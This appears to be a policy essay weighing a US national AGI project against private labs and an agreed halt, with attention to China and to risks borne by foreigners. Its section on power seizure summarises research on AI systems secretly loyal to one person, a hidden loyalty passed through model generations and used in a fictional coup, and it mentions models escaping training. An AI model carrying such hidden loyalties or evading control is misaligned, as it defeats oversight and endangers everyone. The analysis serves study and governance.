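Epoch's May figure isn't strictly about China, since some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. The British figure covers only one skill. Both figures describe existing models, and developers may have better ones they haven't released.

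Following is also easier than leading. A follower knows that a result is possible, can read about some of the methods, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, but if the accusation is true, part of their progress depended on American models. A lab that relied heavily on copying could stay four months behind for years and still be unable to reach AGI first. If American labs slowed down, it would have less to copy and might slow down too.

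Amodei argued in 2025 that a small lead could also become lasting if AI systems sped up AI research. If they made it ten times faster, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months do at today's pace. The length of a lead in months is therefore a poor measure of its value unless the speed of progress stays roughly the same.

The gap in computing power may therefore matter more than the gap in scores. China's chip shortage could leave it years behind if AGI needs far more chips than today's models do, though it may stay close if better algorithms can make up for the shortage. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief, even if mistaken, could lead Chinese officials to start a race.

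### How China has responded to American talk of a race

Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States would face "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He expected Chinese leaders to recognize the importance of AGI for the same reasons as American leaders, once AI began to automate software engineering and companies built enormous data centers.

In a reply to Aschenbrenner's essays, the commentator Richard Hanania found little evidence that China saw AI mainly as a security matter. He compared Aschenbrenner's prediction with an older one, that China would genetically engineer a generation of exceptionally intelligent children. Instead, China imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, for three years. Hanania thought governments often copy their peers rather than work out what would make them most powerful. He feared that if American officials treated AI as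 a weapon, Chinese officials would learn to do the same.

Since then, Americans have given them plenty to copy, including the Commission's call for a program like the Manhattan Project. Chinese leaders have publicly responded to such talk by calling for restraint and cooperation. Two months after the Commission's report, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In July 2025, days after Trump published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. Neither man was replying directly to the Commission. China also has an interest in making these appeals while it is behind, because an agreement to share technology or slow down would help it catch up.

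Some Chinese scientists wanted a crash program to build AGI before the Commission proposed one. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing institute for general AI, urged the government to give AGI the importance it had once given to "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era program that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. Chinese officials therefore didn't need to learn of the idea from Aschenbrenner. More than three years after Zhu's proposal, they had not publicly adopted such a program.

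China could have started a national AGI project in secret, though a project on that scale would need huge numbers of scarce chips. Hanania's claim that China was asleep looks weaker now than in 2024, given how much official attention AI receives. But much of what Aschenbrenner expected to wake Beijing has already happened, and the visible result is a drive for factories, chips and data.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

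American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

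Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. Clayton's task force was still considering such a rule for American labs.

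The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This would be broader than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks mentions the new agreement. The governments also haven't explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check.

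The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, and by early December there were no public reports of results. The two governments have so far agreed to keep talking and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI. In the interview about the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent also said that American labs must keep their lead, because "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two governments can agree to, given their relationship.

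The talks are weak evidence about Chinese aims, since a government racing to build AGI would also want to hear about a rival's accidents. A working channel could provide better evidence, because each side would learn how seriously the other treats a dangerous model.

### If China is not racing

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The German army gave up trying to build one in time for the war in 1942, but the Allies became confident of this only in late 1944, when an intelligence team examined captured papers in Strasbourg. By then the American project was close to success, and it continued even though the German competition that had justified it was gone.

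A government that bases its case on a Chinese threat therefore needs intelligence that could show the threat is smaller than it feared. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a national project have a special body to track rivals' progress. Such a body would be most useful if its analysts were free to report that a rival had stopped or never started, and if the project's leaders had decided in advance how they would respond.

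If China isn't racing to build AGI, the duty to lead loses most of its urgency. It no longer gives American labs a reason to skip safety work or ask the government for emergency help. They might still have a reason to stay ahead, because Chinese companies want to build AGI and could overtake them during a long pause.

The duty to supply depends much less on whether China is racing to build AGI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. An American lab could reasonably help the US military prepare for that even if China were not pursuing superintelligence. Karp's original case for defense software was about threats of this kind.

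The labs would still have a duty to defer to the state if China were not racing to build AGI, and that duty might even be easier to fulfil. If Congress ordered the labs to slow down, their executives could no longer object that obeying would let China build AGI first.

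## Would one national project be safer than several companies?

American companies are racing each other to build AGI, regardless of what China is doing. A single government project would end that competition, and it might be easier to protect from spies. But the people in charge would have no domestic rivals, and they could eventually use AI systems to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. One project would therefore probably be more dangerous than several well-regulated companies. It is less clear whether it would be more dangerous than several weakly regulated companies, which is what the United States had in December 2026.

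### Racing, theft and power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, compares the two arrangements on racing, security and power. A merger would leave no rival companies to race within the country. The benefit may be small, though, since teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competition also leads labs to look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. But customers can't tell whether a model is hiding its aims, so competition does little for the kind of safety that matters most for AGI.

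A national project could widen or narrow the United States' lead over China. Pooling the companies' chips might widen it, giving the United States more time to pause later. But a central project might be slower, because it would have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And if the project's purpose was to beat China, stopping it would be politically hard, even with a large lead.

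In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its rival's enmity. Suppose a merger increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but alarmed China so much that its enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.8:

- before the merger: 0.2/0.4 = 0.5
- after the merger: 0.3/0.8 ≈ 0.38

The United States would be further ahead and less safe. With a milder Chinese reaction, the merger would have made it safer.

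On theft, a single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and closer help from the government. It would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. Suppose each of four companies had a 10 percent chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one model was stolen would be:

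1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

A single project could be three times as likely as any one company to have its model stolen and still be safer than several companies combined. This comparison overstates the single project's advantage if the companies share weaknesses, or if only the best company's model is worth stealing. Forethought also thinks the government could secure several companies, or require them to improve their own security. It expects centralization to do more to keep models from terrorists than from China, which has the resources for a difficult theft and would have an even stronger motive to steal from a single project.

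The clearest drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one company, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but officials could reverse that policy, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals.

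Forethought concludes that the overall effect is very uncertain, but that centralization is probably harmful because it concentrates power. It lists several things that could change this view, and some of them now have more evidence. The case for a single project is stronger because China's chip shortage makes it less likely that China could match an American merger, and because the federal government has not passed binding rules to restrain racing between the companies. But Judge Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for public criticism, which is a reason to worry about giving the same officials the only frontier lab.

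High development costs alone don't imply a monopoly, though some people expect a single project because AGI might become too expensive for more than one developer. If *n* companies share total revenue *R* equally and each spends *C* on development, each makes a profit as long as *R*/*n* is greater than *C*. For example, if AGI earned five times what it cost one company to develop, four companies could still make a profit. Competition would lower prices and therefore revenue, so the real number might be smaller.

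### How a few people could seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this need in three ways.

The most obvious danger is replacing people with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A government that feared war might buy robot soldiers in a hurry and train them to obey both the law and the president, without settling which took priority. The robots might then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

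AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with AI could tell it to make the next generation of models loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, including to models the army later buys. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the risk with a fictional government project, Project Prometheus. Its director fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he has his AI workforce build a hidden loyalty into every new system. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders the army's robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

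Finally, a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research. About three years passed between the release of GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and that of ChatGPT. A company that usually released its models four months after finishing them would then have private use of a model far beyond what the public had.

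All this requires much more capable AI than existed in 2025, when building a secret loyalty into a leading model without anyone noticing would have been very difficult. But if AI comes to do most of the work in armies and ministries, the argument is a serious challenge to Aschenbrenner's view that long-standing constitutional checks deserve more trust than company boards.

He is right to distrust the labs. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders are the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI. But many constitutional checks work only because people can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the country had already learned from the resignations that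 something was wrong. An AI official that obeyed would have given no such warning. A government's record with human staff is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with AI staff.

Aschenbrenner also compares the government with a single company, but several companies and a government could check one another. With only one project, no outside auditor would have AI good enough to find a secret loyalty in its models. The army would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden fault could affect every system it used. With several suppliers, one company's models could monitor another's.

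Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to avoid centralization unless they need it to reduce other risks. They also want government contracts to let AI companies veto especially dangerous projects and uses. Such a veto conflicts with the duty to defer as Hegseth understood it. Congress could resolve part of the conflict by requiring every military model, whoever built it, to refuse to help with a coup. A lab that trained its models to refuse would then be obeying the elected government.

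Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove such safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that no one person could remove all of them, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity to seize power may never try.

### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a central AGI project, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does. Some need new laws and some need research that nobody has finished, but private labs could adopt parts of most of them now.

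| Safeguard | Needs from law | Needs from engineering | What labs could do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous abilities, and a channel for dissent | Stronger protection for whistleblowers | Tests that reliably detect those abilities | Report on a fixed schedule and review dissent independently |
| Emergency pauses | Authority for the president to order one | Tests for the most extreme abilities | Let any technical employee stop a training run briefly |
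| An expert board with binding power | An act of Congress | Ways to show that a model is safe | Give a company board similar powers, though owners could take them back |
| Internal audit and a separate risk team | Possibly a special inspector general | Better estimates of risk | Set up both teams |
| Intelligence on rivals and crisis plans | Access to government intelligence | Little | Plan for theft, a pause or an attempted power grab |
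| Technology to verify treaties | Public money, and later a treaty | Chips that can enforce agreed limits | Help to design and test it |
| A plan for AI that does AI research | None at first | Ways to supervise very fast research | Limit how much AI may speed up the work |

The pause rule is modeled on Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. A junior engineer who saw a model trying to escape its training environment could halt the run through one designated colleague. The engineer would have to justify the decision within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. These requirements would also limit the harm a saboteur could do by faking a safety concern.

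The board would consist of civilians who understand the worst risks from AI. They would vote before a training run, after its first stage, before the project used the model internally and before anyone gave the model wider access. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from the same party. The Department of Energy can reject that board's advice, but the AGI project would have to obey its own board's decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a supermajority for the most serious decisions. If an AGI board had five members and the same party limit, and needed four votes to approve a dangerous step, no party could approve one alone.

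To get approval, the project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. American nuclear regulators expect reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. No regulator has set a comparable figure for AI, and Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause and would reach AGI later.

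She argues that a government project could at least keep to one set of limits without less careful companies undercutting it. That would be an advantage over private labs, though the race with China would still pressure the project to relax those limits. A board created by Congress would be harder to overrule than a company's own policy, which is a good reason to establish it before the project starts.

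Existing law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer worried about AI might find it hard to prove such a danger, because experts disagree on how likely a disaster is. Hastings-Woodhouse favors protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

The research plan has an engineering problem that legislation can't solve. If AI made research 30 times faster, reviewing it as carefully as before would take people at least 30 times as many hours. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore put a hard limit on the speedup. A private lab could adopt the same limit now, but it might fall behind a competitor that didn't.

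These safeguards are mainly meant to prevent accidents and misuse, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to others. To address that problem, Davidson and colleagues would add oversight by congressional committees, courts and, preferably, allied governments. They would also require several people to approve any use of a model without its usual restrictions. If the computer system enforced that rule, even a director willing to ignore a committee would have to follow it, at least until he controlled the people who maintained the system.

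### A national project or an agreed halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject both a national project and lightly regulated companies. They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they write for the team, not the whole institute. They favor an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI development, and rate the options on four risks:

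| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Lightly regulated companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments. If the ratings are right, moving from lightly regulated companies to a national project would reduce only the risk of misuse, by keeping powerful models away from terrorists. It would make war and authoritarian rule more likely, and it would not improve the chances of keeping AI under control.

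Barnett and Scher prefer a halt mainly because nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, and learning how may take decades. Noticing problems and solving them both take time, so a project in a hurry would solve only the easiest ones. They list seven ways it could fail:

- China overtakes the United States.
- Terrorists or hostile states get hold of dangerous AI.
- A rival threatens or starts a war.
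- Progress stalls because of limits on chips or methods.
- The AI is misaligned.
- Superintelligence doesn't give the United States a decisive advantage, perhaps because nuclear weapons still deter it.
- The project's leaders seize power, or politics prevents them from using the AI to make the world safer.

Suppose the project had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each failure, independently of the others. Its chance of avoiding all seven would be:

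0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

Nobody knows how likely these failures are, and some would do little harm. For example, a project that ran out of useful ideas might simply end. But the list shows how much would have to go right for the project to achieve its goals.

Barnett and Scher accept that there isn't enough political support for a halt today. They want governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology to shut down dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. For example, governments could monitor large groups of AI chips and agree in advance on what to do in an emergency. Even a government that doubts AI will escape control might want an off switch to stop terrorists or a rogue AI system.

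A halt would have serious drawbacks. It would delay the benefits of AI and might have to last for decades. It would also need to survive changes of government, which the nuclear deal with Iran did not. Better algorithms could let people train dangerous models with fewer chips, making the halt harder to enforce over time. Central control of computing power could also help an authoritarian government, which is why even the halt doesn't get a low rating on that risk.

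Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends largely on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Barnett and Scher consider this the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon. The Forethought researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, so they worry more about who would control the AI. Anyone unsure which view is right has a good reason to support the off switch, because a national project would need it too. If the project's alignment work failed, it would have to stop and then persuade or force everyone else to stop.

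### Partial state control

The government could control some parts of AGI development without running all of it. Forethought suggests a central project that would do only safety testing and pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Western companies would stop racing to train bigger models, and customers could still choose between suppliers. But the country would no longer have independent developers at the frontier, so a secret loyalty that entered a model during pre-training might survive in every company's products.

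Licensing would leave all the training to companies but require them to get a central body's approval for any model significantly more capable than existing ones. Sanders's bill would create a department with such powers. Companies could still check one another, but they would also still race to reach each new limit, and the country would give up the chance to pool their chips. The licensing body could abuse its power, for instance by delaying the license of a company that had criticized the president. To make that harder, Congress could require written reasons for each decision and let companies appeal quickly to a court.

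A different rule would keep any one company from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold each year, buyers would be about a year behind. Each sale would reduce security by creating another copy that spies could steal. The rule would also reduce the reward for being first, which might be good if companies are racing.

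Defense contracts and public-private partnerships give the state less control than nationalization does. Davidson and colleagues prefer such partnerships to nationalization because they leave more independent centers of power. But a partnership does not give the government the final authority over the system that Aschenbrenner thought it must have. Several governments could also share a project, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines.

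Putting outside evaluators in the labs would require the smallest change. Anthropic has already committed to admitting them, without waiting for a law or a merger. But evaluators who can only report a danger can't stop a training run. They may also miss a model's secret loyalty unless they can examine the training data and use AI as capable as the lab's own. Congress could require labs to pause when evaluators find certain dangers. It could also have the evaluators report to legislators from both parties, so that a president and a chief executive couldn't privately agree to keep a dangerous model secret.

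## Can a duty to one nation govern a technology that puts everyone at risk?

A duty to compatriots can justify protecting them first, but it can't by itself justify exposing everyone else to a serious risk of death. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so if a national race for AGI ended in disaster, most of the dead would be people the service argument doesn't cover.

Cosmopolitans hold that each person's interests count equally, wherever that person lives. They object to a national race to build AGI because outsiders bear the risk without agreeing to it, the labs promised to serve humanity, people in many countries helped build the technology, and loyalty doesn't excuse grave harm to strangers. An advocate of the national duty might be able to answer some of these objections but not others.

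### Risk without a vote

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a company in California builds superintelligence and loses control of it, she could die along with the company's engineers. She never agreed to the project, and she has no vote in the country that could stop it.

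Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulfur into the atmosphere. The climate improves in some countries and gets worse in others. The countries harmed have no democratic way to object, so one country sends soldiers to stop him.

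The philosopher Robert Goodin defended a demanding version of the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). As Fung and Gray summarize his view, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. Under this version, a lab can't exclude the girl in Azerbaijan by saying that its model will probably be safe, because the model could still affect her.

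Robert Dahl, the political scientist who gave the principle its modern form, thought it was very likely the best available general rule for deciding who should have a say, but he worried about its implications. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections because American politics affected them so much. If foreigners deserve a vote on American AI because it affects them, they might seem to deserve one on American interest rates too.

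Weaker versions of the principle avoid this problem. Foreigners might have a claim only when a decision threatens something as basic as their survival, and the claim might be to a hearing instead of a vote. For example, a government might have to study the risks to people abroad and hear their objections before approving a dangerous training run. The United States doesn't have even this limited requirement.

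Some theorists prefer a narrower rule, under which a government owes a vote only to the people it commands. That would normally exclude the girl in Azerbaijan. But Aschenbrenner expects the owner of superintelligence to enforce a nonproliferation agreement worldwide. If the US government decided which technologies other countries could develop, it would be commanding their citizens too.

Foreigners' lack of a vote is a particular problem for the duty to defer. Karp wants engineers to defer to officials because voters can remove those officials, but foreigners can't. A lab that defies the government doesn't give foreigners a vote either, and it may care no more about them than the government does. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on a limit on mass surveillance of Americans, but neither side asked for the same protection for foreigners.

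### What the labs promised

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has to put the beneficiary's interests first. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AGI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power." That April, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told Congress that the organization wanted powerful AI to benefit all of humanity and that he hoped to keep the United States globally competitive. OpenAI apparently saw no conflict between the two aims.

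One clause of OpenAI's Charter conflicts with a national duty to lead. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause has no nationality requirement, so a careful Chinese project could in principle qualify. OpenAI could reply that no project under an authoritarian government would be value-aligned, but it would have to show this about the particular project.

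The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, which came out of a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, include a stronger commitment, that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization." About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the principles. Nick Bostrom proposed almost the same rule in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the common good principle.

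A national project could keep OpenAI's promise of benefits by sharing what it earned. The Asilomar principle would be harder to follow, unless the people running the project treated American leadership purely as a means of helping everyone and were willing to give up that lead if it no longer helped.

These promises may create a firmer obligation than the debt Karp describes. Technology companies didn't ask the state for every benefit, but OpenAI chose to make its promise, and people presumably took jobs there partly because of it. The promise has also become less specific. In *Our principles* (April 2026), OpenAI reserved the right to change its operating principles as it learns more. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026) described the new text as a 180-degree shift from the Charter's position on competing with rival labs. Fortune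 (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, though the statement still refers to "all of humanity."

That phrase has some legal force. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the company's directors to consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security. A director therefore couldn't approve a dangerous training run just because it would help the United States. But he could still argue that an American lead benefits humanity. The officials who obtained the rule also answer to voters in those two states.

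### Who helped to build it?

If technologists owe the United States for its support, as Karp and Zamiska argue, they owe other countries too. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that relies heavily on public money, supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks when the field was unfashionable. Google DeepMind began in London, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and people all over the world wrote the text that models learn from.

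Karp could answer that the American contribution was larger, and that the American military still protects the labs. Both may be true. But even if the labs owe the United States the most, they can't meet that obligation by endangering the others to whom they owe something.

The foreign contribution also gives some countries leverage. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists possible threats, including withholding chipmaking equipment and forbidding citizens to work on American AI projects. Foreign researchers might also become reluctant to help build AGI if they thought it would leave the United States wholly dominant.

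Contribution is a weaker moral argument than risk, though. Based on contribution, the Netherlands, which builds chipmaking machines, has a much stronger claim than Azerbaijan, but people in both countries face the same danger.

### What loyalty permits

In her 1994 essay *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people's first allegiance should be to the community of all human beings. She still accepted that people would care for some more than others. Parents give their own children far more care than other children, she pointed out, without believing that their own matter more, and this is good for children in general. An engineer who accepts Nussbaum's view can work on her own country's defense because dividing responsibility among states usually protects people well, but that justification fails when one state's defense endangers everyone.

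Nussbaum's critics thought she undervalued national loyalty. Charles Taylor argued that democracies need patriotism because they ask citizens to make sacrifices for one another. Gertrude Himmelfarb objected that people enjoy rights only under actual governments, and that no one can be a citizen of the world because no world state exists. These are good reasons to keep national loyalty, but they don't show that it has no limits.

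David Miller goes further than Nussbaum in *On Nationality* (1995). He thinks compatriots owe each other more because a nation is a valuable ethical community in itself, whether or not these special duties benefit humanity. But he accepts that foreigners have basic rights which every nation must respect.

Samuel Scheffler, who also defends special duties, has examined what he calls the distributive objection to them. The objection is that when people who are already well off owe each other extra help, outsiders miss out on that help and their own claims on the group become relatively weaker. This applies closely to AGI, because an American project that gave 340 million mostly prosperous people control of superintelligence would be an extreme case.

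Special duties mostly concern whom to help first. A father may rescue his own child from a fire before two strangers, but he may not protect his child by directing the fire towards the neighbors' house. Still, a ban on imposing any risk would be too strict. Most people think a country may defend itself even if its weapons will probably kill some bystanders, as long as the harm is proportionate to what the defense achieves.

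### A project with a 1 percent risk

Suppose a national project would reduce the chance that a foreign power dominates 340 million citizens by 10 percentage points. It would also add a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, including the citizens. To compare the two, suppose that living under foreign domination is half as bad as dying. Then:

- the benefit to citizens is 340 million × 0.10 × 0.5, equivalent to preventing 17 million deaths;
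- the expected deaths among citizens are 340 million × 0.01 = 3.4 million;
- the expected deaths among outsiders are 7.66 billion × 0.01 = 76.6 million.

| View | What it compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only citizens count | 17 million against 3.4 million | Go ahead |
| Everyone counts equally | 17 million against 80 million | Stop |
| Each citizen counts *w* times as much as an outsider | 13.6 million × *w* against 76.6 million | Go ahead only if *w* is above 5.6 |
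| Loyalty can't excuse disproportionate harm to outsiders | A net gain of 13.6 million for citizens against 76.6 million deaths abroad | Stop |
| Everyone at risk has an equal vote | 340 million citizens against 7.66 billion outsiders | Outsiders decide |

Even if domination were as bad as death, the benefit to citizens would only double to 34 million, so someone who counted everyone equally would still stop. Someone who accepts special duties might think compatriots count six times as much when a government hands out aid, but it wouldn't follow that the government may kill six strangers to save one citizen.

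Equal votes may seem unfair to the citizens, who have more at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. In this example, each citizen has 0.05 at stake from domination and 0.01 from catastrophe, six times as much as an outsider. The citizens' share of the votes would be:

(340 million × 6) ÷ (340 million × 6 + 7.66 billion) ≈ 0.21

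Citizens would still have only about a fifth of the votes. But outsiders might vote for the project if they feared the rival too.

### Would outsiders gain from a democratic lead?

So far the example assumes that the foreign power threatens only the citizens. Supporters of Amodei's entente would say that it threatens nearly everyone. If the project also reduced the danger of domination by 10 points for 6 billion people in other countries, the extra benefit would be:

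6 billion × 0.10 × 0.5 = 300 million

The total benefit would be 317 million, far more than the 80 million expected deaths. A cosmopolitan who looks only at expected harms would have to support the project. This is the best reply to the cosmopolitan objection, and it doesn't depend on any special duty to Americans.

But the project might also make it more likely that the United States would dominate those 6 billion people. For the project to be worthwhile, they would have to receive at least 63 million of the 80 million needed, since citizens supply the other 17 million:

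63 million ÷ (6 billion × 0.5) = 0.021

Their risk of domination by anyone would therefore have to fall by at least 2.1 points. If the project made Chinese domination 10 points less likely but American domination 9 points more likely, the risk would fall by only 1 point, which would be too little, assuming both kinds of domination were equally bad.

American domination might be less bad than Chinese domination, because courts, journalists and opposition parties restrain the American government. But they mostly protect people inside the country. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an attack on Amodei's January 2026 essay, argues that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people, while foreigners mainly need to know whether it is aggressive abroad. The article lists American invasions, coups and threats, and concludes that China is the more trustworthy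 power. That conclusion goes too far, because China threatens to take Taiwan by force, and a government that nobody at home can restrain may become more aggressive once it has superintelligence. But the article is right to focus on aggression abroad when considering people who can't vote in either country.

Outsiders will answer this question differently. People in Taiwan or Japan may want an American lead more than many Americans do, while Iran has recently been at war with the United States. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also means ensuring access for everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power and money are scarcest. About 60 countries, including India, France and China, signed the summit's declaration in favor of inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain didn't. Many of the governments that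 signed evidently want more than protection by a superpower, though their signatures don't show which country they would prefer to see in the lead.

Advocates of a national project can also reply that only states can enforce anything. Bostrom and colleagues partly accept this, although they start from the interests of all humanity. They suggest that if a worldwide catastrophe were otherwise likely, it might be worth favoring a path that gave one actor a decisive advantage it could use to stabilize the world. That is a reason to want a state with the power to stop dangerous projects, but not for that state to put its own citizens first.

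### Can a promised benefit stand in for consent?

Aschenbrenner would offer other countries a share of the benefits, and Bostrom and colleagues explain why fairness requires something like this. Nobody could compensate the girl in Azerbaijan after a catastrophe killed her, so Bostrom and colleagues propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which people should receive something for bearing the risk, whether or not the harm occurs.

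An AGI project could not pay everyone in advance for the risk it imposes on them. If $10,000 were enough to compensate the average person for a 1 percent chance of death, paying 8 billion people would take $80 trillion, about as much as the whole world produced in 2017. A successful project might be able to pay later, because superintelligence could make the world far richer. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of it would give everyone $40,000 a year.

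Even generous compensation would not be the same as consent. A drug company can't test a dangerous medicine on people without their consent, even if it promises them a lifetime supply should the medicine work. They may not want to take the chance, and nobody else is entitled to decide what compensation would make the risk acceptable to them. Outsiders would also face the commitment problem that weakens Amodei's offer.

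A better argument appeals to what people would agree to if asked. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows for certain who will build superintelligence, so most countries would benefit from agreeing now to share the gains, much as homeowners benefit from insurance. They apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather have guaranteed control over their own lives than a 10 percent chance of control over ten lives. If that is right, outsiders would ask for secure rights as well as money.

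Governments could also give actual consent by signing a treaty. Their consent would mean most before any country had superintelligence, while the others could still refuse without being at that country's mercy. Even then, it would be imperfect, because Azerbaijan has an authoritarian government and its president could accept the risk on the girl's behalf without asking her parents.

### What could replace a national project?

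Forethought's research note proposes a multinational project modeled on Intelsat, an international consortium that built a network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Each founder could shut down the project's data centers, and the model's weights would stay encrypted unless six founders agreed to unlock them.

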